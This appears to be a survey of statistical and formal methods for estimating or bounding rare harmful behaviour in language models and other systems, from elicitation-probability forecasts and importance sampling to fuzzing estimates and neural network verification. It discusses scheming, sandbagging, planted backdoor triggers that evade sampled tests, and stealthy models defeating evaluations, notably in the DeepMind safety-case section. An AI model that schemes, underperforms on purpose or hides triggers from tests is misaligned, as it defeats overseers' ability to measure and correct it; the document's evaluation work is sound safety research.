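A pass/fail count doesn't show how likely each message was to draw a harmful reply. A message that drew a safe reply may have had a one-in-ten chance of drawing a harmful one, or a one-in-a-billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this chance, which it calls the elicitation probability, for each message and uses it to predict failures too rare to appear in the sample. The paper calculates the probability from the model's next-token probabilities or estimates it by sampling many replies.

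The forecast depends on an assumption about the most dangerous messages. Jones and colleagues give a message with elicitation probability $p$ the score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and assume that for high scores

$$\ln \Pr(\psi > q) \approx a q + b.$$

Here $\Pr(\psi > q)$ is the share of messages that score above $q$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The method fits this straight line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extends it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect such a line, since the highest values of many distributions follow one of three patterns, including this one.

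Suppose the worst of 100 messages typically has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The tenfold increase in messages multiplied the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. If the assumption holds, each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two thirds again. The worst of 10,000 messages then has a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. The developer could predict a noticeable risk at that scale without having seen any harmful replies.

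Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 messages to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, an error that gives a developer false confidence. They also forecast the chance that at least one reply in a whole deployment would contain a given harmful text. From samples of 1,000 messages, those forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

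These forecasts come without a stated confidence, so they are not certificates. They also fail if the worst messages work differently from the ten used to fit the line. Suppose one message in 100,000 contains a planted trigger that always produces a harmful reply. A sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no trigger, in which case the fitted line is the same as it would be for a model without one. The developer therefore has to assume that the worst messages continue the pattern of the less harmful ones, even though the method avoids assuming that similar messages get similar scores.

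In their experiments, Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and drew the sample and the simulated deployment from the same distribution. They acknowledge that attackers who adapt their messages to the model would break that condition, and they suggest updating the forecast during deployment with data from actual users.

### Failure rates near one in a billion

For systems that can cause severe harm, even one failure in a million uses may be too many. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies this standard to a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The main evidence was that the model did badly on tests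 of stealth and of situational awareness, its ability to understand and use facts about its own circumstances.

The six reviewers argue that developers of systems capable of severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around $10^{-9}$, and that no known method can do this by testing a system only from outside. Their reasons are that enough evidence is difficult to collect and that the assumptions behind the statistics may not hold.

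Doubt about the assumptions may be a greater obstacle than the need for the three billion clean tests in the table above, because more tests don't reduce that doubt. Suppose a developer has run those tests but thinks there is a 1% chance that the judge misses an important kind of failure, in which case the true rate could be one in a million. That possibility alone contributes $0.01 \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-8}$ to the expected failure rate, ten times the target.

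DeepMind also had much less evidence than the number of tests suggests. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. Even if these had been random draws from real use, three passes would only bound the failure rate at 63%, compared with 24% for eleven. The reviewers add that a sufficiently stealthy model would defeat the tests meant to detect it.

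One answer is that DeepMind never tried to prove a failure rate. A few difficult tests could be good evidence that a model lacks an ability altogether, just as a person who cannot solve simple equations will not solve hard ones. The reviewers accept the results as moderate evidence about the tasks tested, but only weak evidence that the model lacks the abilities that matter in deployment. DeepMind had itself warned that its tests might be too specific and that the model might have underperformed on purpose. It also had a chance to comment on a draft of the review.

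The $10^{-9}$ standard is open to question. The reviewers were unsure whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and such a strict target makes little sense for a research exercise. The figure also needs a unit, which in aviation is usually an hour of flight. For a chatbot that answers a billion messages a day, a rate of $10^{-9}$ per message would still mean about one severe failure a day.

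Traffic on that scale could provide three billion tests in three days. But by then any failures would have happened to real users, and the developer would still need a judge that could recognise them.

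## Searches that also estimate a probability

Several methods steer towards failures, as test search does, and also track how probable those failures are. Some produce a bound on the failure probability, but most produce an estimate, which can be too low.

### Reweighting replies from an altered model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. With randomness switched off, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

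Drawing 10,000 replies per message is slow, so the paper uses importance sampling. The tester builds an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, draws replies from it, and corrects for the alteration. If $p(r \mid x)$ is the original model's probability of writing reply $r$ to message $x$, and $q(r \mid x)$ is the altered model's, the estimated probability of a harmful reply is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(r_i \mid x)}{q(r_i \mid x)}\,h(r_i),$$

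where $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are replies from the altered model and $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model writes a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the altered model writes it every second time. Each occurrence then gets a weight of 0.0002. If it appears 250 times in 500 replies, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. Five hundred replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful reply at all.

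Angell and colleagues alter the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, equal to the difference between the average activations on unsafe and safe examples. They keep the altered model close to the original because a large difference between the two can make the sample weights very uneven and the estimate unreliable. One way to do this is to blend the two models' next-token probabilities. Another is to let the altered model write only the first few tokens and the original model write the rest.

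With 1,000 replies per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. For probabilities around $10^{-4}$, 500 replies could be enough. The method also worked for estimating the probability of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many runs, but a single run can be badly wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful reply A with probability $10^{-6}$ and harmful reply B with probability $10^{-4}$, while the altered model gives A half the time and B only once in 100,000 tries. In 99.5% of runs with 500 replies, B never appears and the estimate is about $10^{-6}$, a hundred times too low. In the remaining runs, B appears with a weight of 10 and the estimate is about 0.02. Almost every developer who ran the method once would therefore be falsely reassured.

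Checking the estimates against ordinary sampling can't reveal this problem when the probabilities are very low. Some of the paper's estimates are as small as $5 \times 10^{-12}$, and 10,000 ordinary replies contain almost no information about a number of that size. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on closed models.

Each estimate applies to one wording of one request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them stronger attacks. Paraphrasing one request to Llama-3.1-8B raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. If the severity score is this probability and the kernel value between the two wordings is 0.99, the norm bound $B$ has to be at least 2.

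The estimates for many messages can also help predict the worst case among new ones. If 1% of messages have more than a 10% chance of drawing a harmful reply, then 300 new messages from the same distribution have a 95% chance of including at least one such message. Such predictions were accurate when the researchers used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the other 70%. Like the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, they depend on new messages resembling the old ones.

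### Adding up harmful branches

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, so all its possible replies to a prompt form a tree. Each branch is a possible next token with a known probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path from the root gives the probability that the reply begins with those tokens. Nazeri and colleagues search this tree for harmful replies and add up the probabilities of the ones they find. The tester supplies one prompt, a judge and access to the model's probabilities and activations. The result is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply to that prompt, along with examples.

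Suppose the search finds a harmful beginning with three tokens whose probabilities are 0.1, 0.02 and 0.5. The model writes this beginning with probability 0.001, the product of the three. Suppose the search also finds a harmful beginning on a separate branch, with probability 0.0004. One reply cannot follow both branches, so the two probabilities add up to 0.0014. Unexplored branches can only increase this total, so the true probability of a harmful beginning is at least 0.0014, however the search chose which branches to explore.

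A bad search strategy therefore gives a weak bound but never a false one. This is a major advantage over a Gaussian process's confidence band, which a bad kernel can make wrong. Nazeri and colleagues choose the next branch by combining its probability with how closely the model's activations resemble those for harmful replies. They have not proved that this is a good guide, but the bound holds even if it isn't.

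The bound depends on the judge. The search stops at a harmful beginning and counts every possible continuation as harmful, so the judge must never reverse a harmful verdict as the reply gets longer. A list of forbidden words meets this condition, and three of the paper's four experiments used lists of three terms. But such a list also counts a refusal as harmful if it mentions one of the terms. A judge that reads for meaning might object to an opening sentence and then accept the whole reply. With such a judge, the search could count only finished replies, each of which has a tiny probability. Even if the model gives every token in a 128-token reply a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of about one in 700,000.

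In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B at a temperature of 0.6, with each token drawn from the ten most likely. Using 1,000 tokens of computation, the search proved that the probability of a harmful reply was at least $7.8 \times 10^{-8}$. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation found no harmful reply, and the upper limit of its two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval was 0.047. The true probability could therefore be anywhere from about 1 in 13 million to about 1 in 21.

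The two limits differ by a factor of about 600,000 because each comes from a small amount of evidence, and neither is a good estimate of the true probability. The upper limit corresponds to roughly 77 harmless replies in a row, and bringing it down to the lower limit would take almost 50 million. The lower limit covers only the branches that the search reached, and the rest of the tree may contain more probable harmful branches.

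The lower bound can still disprove some claims. For example, a bound of $7.8 \times 10^{-8}$ disproves a developer's claim that a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt less than once in a billion tries. If the true probability were equal to the bound, ordinary sampling would need about 13 million replies on average to find one harmful reply. The search can also expose unusual causes of failure. In one experiment, it found an improbable token after which the model wrote harmful replies.

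For other settings, the lower bound was too small to be useful. For Phi-4 at a temperature of 0.4, it was about $4 \times 10^{-34}$, which proves only that the probability is not zero. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs an upper bound. The search could compute one by adding up the probabilities of the finished harmless replies in the tree and subtracting the total from 1, but a long answer can have a vast number of harmless versions.

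### Reaching rare behaviour in stages

Subset simulation, a method from engineering, estimates a small probability by multiplying several larger ones. Eshra and colleagues use it in RARETRAP, the method behind their estimates of runaway replies. The tester chooses a distribution of prompts, a severity score $f$ and a failure threshold $\lambda$. With intermediate thresholds $\lambda_1 < \dots < \lambda_{m-1} < \lambda$, the failure probability is

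$$\Pr(f \ge \lambda) = \Pr(f \ge \lambda_1)\,\Pr(f \ge \lambda_2 \mid f \ge \lambda_1)\cdots\Pr(f \ge \lambda \mid f \ge \lambda_{m-1}).$$

In a test of Qwen3-14B, for example, RARETRAP scored each prompt by the length of the reply, and the failure threshold was again 20,000 tokens. Of the first 1,000 random prompts, the top 100 drew replies of at least 440 tokens. RARETRAP made small random changes to these 100 prompts and rejected any change that brought the reply below 440 tokens. A further acceptance rule kept the new prompts representative of all prompts in the distribution that draw replies at least that long.

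In the resulting set of 1,000 prompts, the top 100 drew replies of at least 645 tokens, and RARETRAP repeated the procedure from those 100. In the third set, about 331 of the 1,000 prompts drew replies that reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated failure probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331, or about 0.33%. Each new set reuses 100 prompts from the previous one, so the estimate took 2,800 tests.

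The advantage over random sampling is small at this failure rate, since 2,800 random prompts would produce about nine failures, but it is larger for rarer failures. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, RARETRAP estimated a probability of about 1 in 3,000 from 3,700 tests, while as many random prompts would produce only about one failure. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's runaway replies, hidden reasoning used up the whole token budget, so the user would have seen no text. Unlike the two methods above, RARETRAP needs only a model's replies, so it works on closed models.

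Eshra and colleagues stress that these percentages do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. RARETRAP builds each prompt from 200 random numbers, which it converts into 40 points in a small model's embedding space and then into the nearest tokens. Claude's provider blocked 73% of these prompts with a safety filter.

RARETRAP's probability estimate has no guaranteed error limit. The researchers compared it with random sampling in four cases, running RARETRAP five times in each. In every case, the average estimate fell within random sampling's 95% interval. They make no claim about its accuracy for probabilities much smaller than those they compared.

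The method depends on prompts that draw moderately severe behaviour leading the search to prompts that draw severe behaviour. If the first set of prompts misses a rare trigger, and similar prompts without the trigger draw short replies, later sets concentrate on other prompts that draw fairly long replies. The final estimate can then leave out the trigger completely.

Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that a coarse severity score causes another error. Suppose a judge gives whole-number scores, and so many of the 1,000 prompts tie that 300 score at or above the cut-off for the top 100. The true share at or above the cut-off is about 30%, but the formula uses 10%, so this stage lowers the final estimate by a factor of three. A judge that only passes or fails a reply gives the method no intermediate thresholds.

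### Estimating the failing share of a domain

Part-X, the method of Pedrielli and colleagues, is for systems with a few numerical inputs, such as aircraft simulators. The tester supplies a box-shaped search domain, a robustness function and a maximum number of simulations. Part-X divides the box into regions and labels each one as satisfying the requirement, violating it or undecided. It also estimates the failing volume, the share of the box in which the system fails. This share equals the failure rate if the reference distribution is uniform over the box.

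The paper also describes the volume as the probability that a failing input exists, but these are different quantities. If 0.07% of the box fails, a failing input certainly exists.

Part-X fits a separate Gaussian process in each undecided region and chooses some of its tests there by expected improvement. It labels a region as satisfying if the model predicts with enough confidence that robustness is positive throughout, and as violating if the model predicts with enough confidence that it is negative throughout. Otherwise it cuts the region in half and repeats the process. Labelled regions still receive some tests, and Part-X withdraws a label that no longer fits the results. The separate models can handle jumps and kinks in robustness that a single Gaussian process would fit poorly. Part-X can also analyse tests chosen by another search, which the zero-failure formula cannot do.

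The theory makes five assumptions:

1. The domain is closed and bounded.
2. The robustness function is smooth within each of a collection of regions, though it may jump between them.
3. The tester knows the variance and length scales of the Gaussian process.
4. The first tests in a region produce a model that passes cross-validation, a check of its predictions against results left out of the fit.
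5. The robustness function is bounded.

Part-X itself breaks the third assumption, because it estimates the variance from the test results. A developer of a real system would also have to estimate the length scales.

The main theorem has a more serious problem. Let $G$ be the part of the domain $\mathcal{X}$ that Part-X has labelled as satisfying, and $F$ the part where the system actually fails. The theorem limits the volume of $G \cap F$, the failures that Part-X has missed. But it holds only under the condition that

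$$\operatorname{vol}(G \cap F) \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\operatorname{vol}(G)}{\operatorname{vol}(\mathcal{X})},$$

together with a similar limit for the regions labelled as violating, where $\varepsilon$ is the error the tester will tolerate. The theorem therefore assumes that the missed volume is small in order to conclude that it is probably small.

Pedrielli and colleagues try to remove this condition with a lemma that bounds, round by round, the probability that it holds. But for each new round, the proof uses a result that already assumes the condition in that round, so the argument appears to be circular. The later theorems depend on this argument. The proof also uses a learning-theory result about independent random samples, although Part-X selects many of its tests by expected improvement.

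Even if the theorem were sound, its guarantee would be weak for small samples. The guaranteed probability is the product of one factor per region. For a region with 40 tests and an error allowance of 5%, that factor is at most about 0.72. With ten such regions, the guaranteed probability is at most about 4%. The failing volume is therefore an estimate rather than a proven bound.

Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a simulated F-16 with an automatic system for avoiding the ground. The inputs were the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and a simulation counted as a failure if the aircraft hit the ground within 15 seconds. They ran Part-X 50 times at each starting altitude, with 5,000 simulations per run, and compared it with random sampling using the same number of simulations.

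| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X runs with a crash | Random runs with a crash | Part-X estimate of failing volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2,338 | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2,338.4 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2,338.5 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2,350 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2,400 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 |

At 2,300 feet, Part-X's estimate was close to the random sampling figure of $6.8 \times 10^{-4}$. Part-X was also better at finding rare crashes, but its estimates are harder to interpret when it finds none. Between 2,338.4 and 2,338.5 feet, the lowest margin it found rose from −0.04 to +0.06 feet, which suggests that crashes stop between these altitudes. Yet the estimated failing volume hardly changed.

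At 2,338.5 feet, the estimates from the 50 runs had a 95% interval from 0 to $8.8 \times 10^{-6}$. This interval describes how much the estimate varied between runs, so it does not cover errors that all the runs share. The 250,000 random simulations at that altitude also produced no crash, so the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit on the crash probability of $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ with 95% confidence. That limit is only slightly higher than the top of the interval and requires no Gaussian process. At 2,350 feet, the top of the Part-X interval is about 250 times lower than the random sampling limit, but this improvement depends entirely on the Gaussian process model being right.

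### Undiscovered behaviour in fuzzing

Software engineers have a similar problem with fuzzing, which runs a program on millions of automatically generated inputs to find crashes. If none of the inputs causes a crash, the engineer wants to know the residual risk, the probability that the next input will cause one. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) estimates an upper limit on this risk using a method ecologists use for undiscovered species.

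The method sorts inputs by the behaviour they cause, such as the path they take through the program's code. If $f_1$ is the number of behaviours that have appeared exactly once in $n$ inputs, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next input will show a new behaviour is

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

To see why this works, imagine removing one of the $n$ inputs at random and treating it as the next one. Its behaviour is new to the other $n-1$ inputs exactly when that behaviour appeared only once, which has probability $f_1/n$. If each input causes one behaviour, and behaviour $i$ has a fixed probability $p_i$, then

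$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the probability that the last input shows a behaviour that no other input showed. A first crash would be a new behaviour, so the probability of a crash cannot be higher than this. The Good–Turing formula estimates this limit from the data, but the estimate may be too low.

Böhme tested the image library libjpeg-turbo with the fuzzer AFL. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours, the program had not crashed, the number of such paths had fallen to 95, and the estimate was about ten times lower.

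If the inputs had been independent random draws, the zero-failure formula would have given an upper limit on the crash rate after 12 hours of about 1 in 20 million, much lower than the Good–Turing estimate. The Good–Turing estimate is higher because it also counts new paths that do not cause crashes. This makes it more useful for discovering unfamiliar behaviour, which a crash detector or a judge might not recognise as a failure.

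The computer scientist John Rushby argued in 1992 that software behaves discontinuously, so tests of some cases provide little evidence about the others. Part of the answer in Böhme (2018), *Assurance in Software Testing*, is that the Good–Turing estimate does not assume that similar inputs behave alike. It gives the total probability of all undiscovered behaviour without predicting which inputs cause it. A hidden trigger that almost no input contains adds almost nothing to that probability, however harmful it is.

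The formula assumes that the probabilities $p_i$ stay fixed, but AFL changes them. When an input reaches a new path, AFL saves it and modifies it to create further inputs, which makes neighbouring paths easier to reach. An estimate based on earlier inputs can therefore be too low for the next ones. In the libjpeg-turbo test, the number of paths found seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 after nearly six hours. AFL then found a way into many new paths, and the total was above 4,900 by 12 hours.

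Böhme argues that this bias disappears in a long test, because AFL eventually finds so few new paths that it is in effect modifying the same saved inputs at random. In experiments on six programs, the estimates became more accurate over time. But an engineer who stops early may stop just before a surge of discoveries. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) gave the first mathematical analysis of this bias and proposed new estimators to deal with it.

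Another common error is to count individual pieces of code instead of whole paths, which makes the estimate too high because one input can reach many new pieces at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the 100th input enters a new part of a program and the number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Their estimator instead counts the inputs that reached at least one piece seen only once, which gives 3 out of 100. On eight real programs, its median error was about a fifth of the Good–Turing error. They designed it for inputs from a fixed distribution, but it was also more accurate than Good–Turing in tests with adaptive fuzzers.

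The chatbot's developer could use the Good–Turing formula by sorting replies into kinds of behaviour. If 12 kinds appear exactly once in 3,000 random conversations, the estimated chance that the next conversation shows a new kind is 0.4%. If a search chose the 3,000 tests, the same calculation would estimate the chance for the search's next test, not for the next user's conversation. The estimate could also be too low, because a search that finds a new kind of failure will usually send more messages like the one that caused it.

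## Proving a property for every input

A low estimated failure probability still leaves room for failures. Formal verification tries to rule them out completely. The tester defines a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and a property $\psi$ that the output must have, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that

$$\psi(N(x)) \text{ is true for every } x \in \mathcal{X},$$

where $N(x)$ is the network's output for input $x$. The verifier can give three answers. "Proved" means that no input in the set breaks the property. "Refuted" comes with a counterexample, an input that does break it. "Unknown" means that the calculation was too rough to decide or ran out of time.

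*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes local robustness as the most widely studied property. A classifier is locally robust if it gives the same label to every input within a small distance of a given one. For a photograph, the set of inputs might contain every version in which each brightness value changes by at most one step out of 255. A small colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, so there are more than $10^{1,465}$ versions. Nobody can run them all, so the verifier has to reason about the whole set at once.

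### Interval bounds

The simplest method calculates an interval for every number inside the network, one layer at a time. If a layer computes $y = Wx + b$ and its inputs lie between $l_x$ and $u_x$, its outputs lie between

$$l_y = W^+ l_x + W^- u_x + b \quad\text{and}\quad u_y = W^+ u_x + W^- l_x + b,$$

where $W^+$ contains the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and the second computes $z = y_1 + y_2$. Both $y_1$ and $y_2$ lie in [−2, 2], so the interval method concludes that $z$ lies in [−4, 4]. But $x_2$ cancels out and $z = 2x_1$, so the true range is [−2, 2]. The interval method treats $y_1$ and $y_2$ as independent, but they can't both be 2 at once, because $y_1$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$ and $y_2$ only when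 $x_2 = -1$. As a result, the method returns "unknown" for the property $z < 3$, even though it is true.

The calculated range always contains the true one, so the method never proves a false property. However, the error can grow quickly with the network's depth. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced tighter bounds with intervals in parts of some image classifiers. This moved the lower limits on the outputs by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 in one with six such layers.

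### Linear bounds and branching

A method called CROWN avoids much of this error by bounding each output between two linear functions of the original inputs. In the example, substituting the first layer into the second gives $z = 2x_1$, so the computed range is exact.

Real networks also apply a non-linear function between layers. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the number $y$ entering a ReLU lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, CROWN uses the bounds

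$$\lambda y \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(y-l),$$

where $\lambda$ can be any slope between 0 and 1. Suppose the example network applies ReLU to $y_1$ and $y_2$ before adding them. The upper bound on each is $y/2 + 1$, so

$$z \le \frac{y_1 + y_2}{2} + 2 = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

Interval arithmetic would give an upper bound of 4, and the true maximum is 2. A verifier used to prove that $z < 2.5$ would still return "unknown".

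Branch-and-bound resolves such cases by splitting the problem into parts, for example according to whether each ReLU's input is negative:

- If $y_1$ is negative, its ReLU outputs zero, so $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(y_2) \le 2$.
- If $y_1$ is not negative but $y_2$ is, then $z = y_1 \le 2$.
- If neither is negative, then $z = y_1 + y_2 = 2x_1 \le 2$.

These cases cover every input, and $z$ stays below 2.5 in all of them, which proves the property. Given enough time, a verifier that keeps splitting will always reach "proved" or "refuted" for a ReLU network. But 50 undecided ReLUs can produce up to $2^{50}$ cases, or about $10^{15}$. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, needs fewer cases because it adjusts the slope $\lambda$ separately for each neuron, and it checks thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

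The linear bounds limit how much the output can change across the input set, and the verifier calculates them from the network's weights. A regret bound relies on similar information about smoothness, but the tester has to assume it by choosing a kernel and a norm limit $B$. If $B$ is too small, the confidence band can wrongly indicate that a failing message passes. A verifier whose bounds are too loose returns "unknown" rather than a false result. However, the verifier needs access to the weights and a network small enough for the calculation.

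### Networks that verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The networks included image classifiers, aircraft controllers and small vision transformers, and ranged in size from 275 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN won, solving 2,575 problems in the main track.

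It won again in 2026. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92%. Its developers built it in two months using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

The share solved varies between problem sets, as these examples from 2026 show.

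| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Wear of aircraft parts (Collins RUL) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 100% |
| Image generation (cGAN) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 95% |
| Image classification (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 84% |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |

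The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a property is to prove. The image generators include some of the largest networks, but only five of their inputs vary. In some problems for the 138-million-parameter network, only one pixel can change.

The overall 94% also depends on the choice of problems. Almost a third of them concern two networks that classify sentences, each with about 4,000 parameters. On a set of image problems chosen for difficulty, α,β-CROWN solved 63%. The networks in the transformer set have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, while the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million.

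One competitor, SobolBox, uses test search instead of a proof. It spreads test inputs evenly over the set, searches for extreme outputs near the most promising ones, and can report that a property holds if it finds no violation. In 2025, the organisers scored its answers in two ways. Under the strict rule, they accepted 1,122 of its "property holds" verdicts. When they also accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by no more than a millionth, they accepted only 740 and counted the other 382 as wrong, because another tool had found a violation or near-violation that the search had missed.

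Proper verifiers can be wrong too, because they have bugs. The 2026 organisers counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for another leading tool, NeuralSAT. Rounding is another source of error, since many proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact. In 2025, some counterexamples violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another. The organisers hope to eventually require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

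Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin bounded the output of a network with one very wide hidden layer. Its weights took up about 4 GB, and the calculation needed 27 GB on one GPU or 13.5 GB on each of two. Branching can require far more memory relative to the network's size. For a digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights, the adjustable slopes for 4,096 cases took up about 1.5 GB. A language model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB for its weights at two bytes each, and a verifier would need more memory to store bounds.

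### The complexity of verification

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check once found, but a fast method for finding one whenever one exists would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that researchers consider hard.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can detect that this clause fails:

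$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - a - b - (1-c)\bigr).$$

It outputs 1 when $a$ and $b$ are false and $c$ is true, and 0 for every other choice. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so a second output adds up

$$\min(x, 1-x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$$

over all variables. This sum is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that can always decide whether such an input exists can solve any 3-SAT puzzle. VNN-COMP uses networks of this kind, with up to 100 variables, to check verifiers against known answers.

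NP-completeness alone does not show that verification takes exponential time. Researchers used to support that claim with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT needs exponential time. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes how an AI system at OpenAI refuted the hypothesis that month with a computer-checked proof. The hypothesis can therefore no longer support what Vorobyov and Ilyushin wrote earlier that year, that a complete verifier must use a search that takes exponential time in the worst case.

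If P does not equal NP, which is still unknown, no verifier can solve every ReLU problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But some running times are slower than polynomial and still faster than exponential. One example is $2^{n/\log_2 n}$ steps, which still comes to about $10^{30}$ steps for $n = 1{,}000$. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT would not necessarily make verification much faster either, because rewriting a network as a 3-SAT problem can make the problem far larger.

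### Language models

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that can only send messages and read replies needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the size of the input set. As with Srivastava's pair of chatbots, tests on all but one of the 100,000 messages in the example pool cannot distinguish a safe chatbot from one that fails only on the untested message.

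With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ messages of ten tokens, too many to test one by one. Regret bounds avoid the need to test them all by assuming that similar messages have similar scores, and statistical certificates avoid it by allowing a small failure rate. A verifier with access to the weights can in principle check many messages with one calculation.

Agarwal and colleagues propose converting a transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a finite number of states, for which verification methods already exist. Their procedure builds a table with a row and a column for every text up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table has 2.5 billion rows, so the conversion is also limited by how quickly the number of texts grows with length.

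*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proves a narrower property, for the task of choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani made a model of GPT-2's size easier to verify by removing its normalisation layers and replacing an attention head with a short program that selects earlier tokens by fixed rules. The proof covers a circuit with three connections inside this altered model and a list of 1,280 prompts. The circuit chooses the correct mark for every prompt on the list, even if each number in its last internal vector changes by up to 0.01.

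Running the circuit on the 1,280 prompts would have been enough to check its choices. The proof adds the guarantee about small internal changes, which cover infinitely many vectors. It does not cover the rest of the language model or other prompts, and a solver found a prompt outside the list on which the circuit fails. Somani had first looked for a small circuit without replacing any attention heads, but the best candidate, with 17 connections, got one of 512 new prompts wrong.

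*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool that verifies a model's replies to one given prompt. At each step, the tool keeps the most likely next tokens until they cover a chosen share of the probability, say 90%, or reach a maximum number, say three. It repeats this up to a set reply length, then calculates the exact probability that the resulting texts have some property, such as containing more male than female terms. With three tokens per step, there are 59,049 possible ten-token texts.

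The result covers only the branches the tool keeps. If these contain 90% of the probability at each step, a ten-token reply stays within them about 35% of the time, because $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. For a 200-token reply, the chance is less than one in a billion. The model's ordinary replies could therefore be biased often, even if the tool's texts never contain biased terms.

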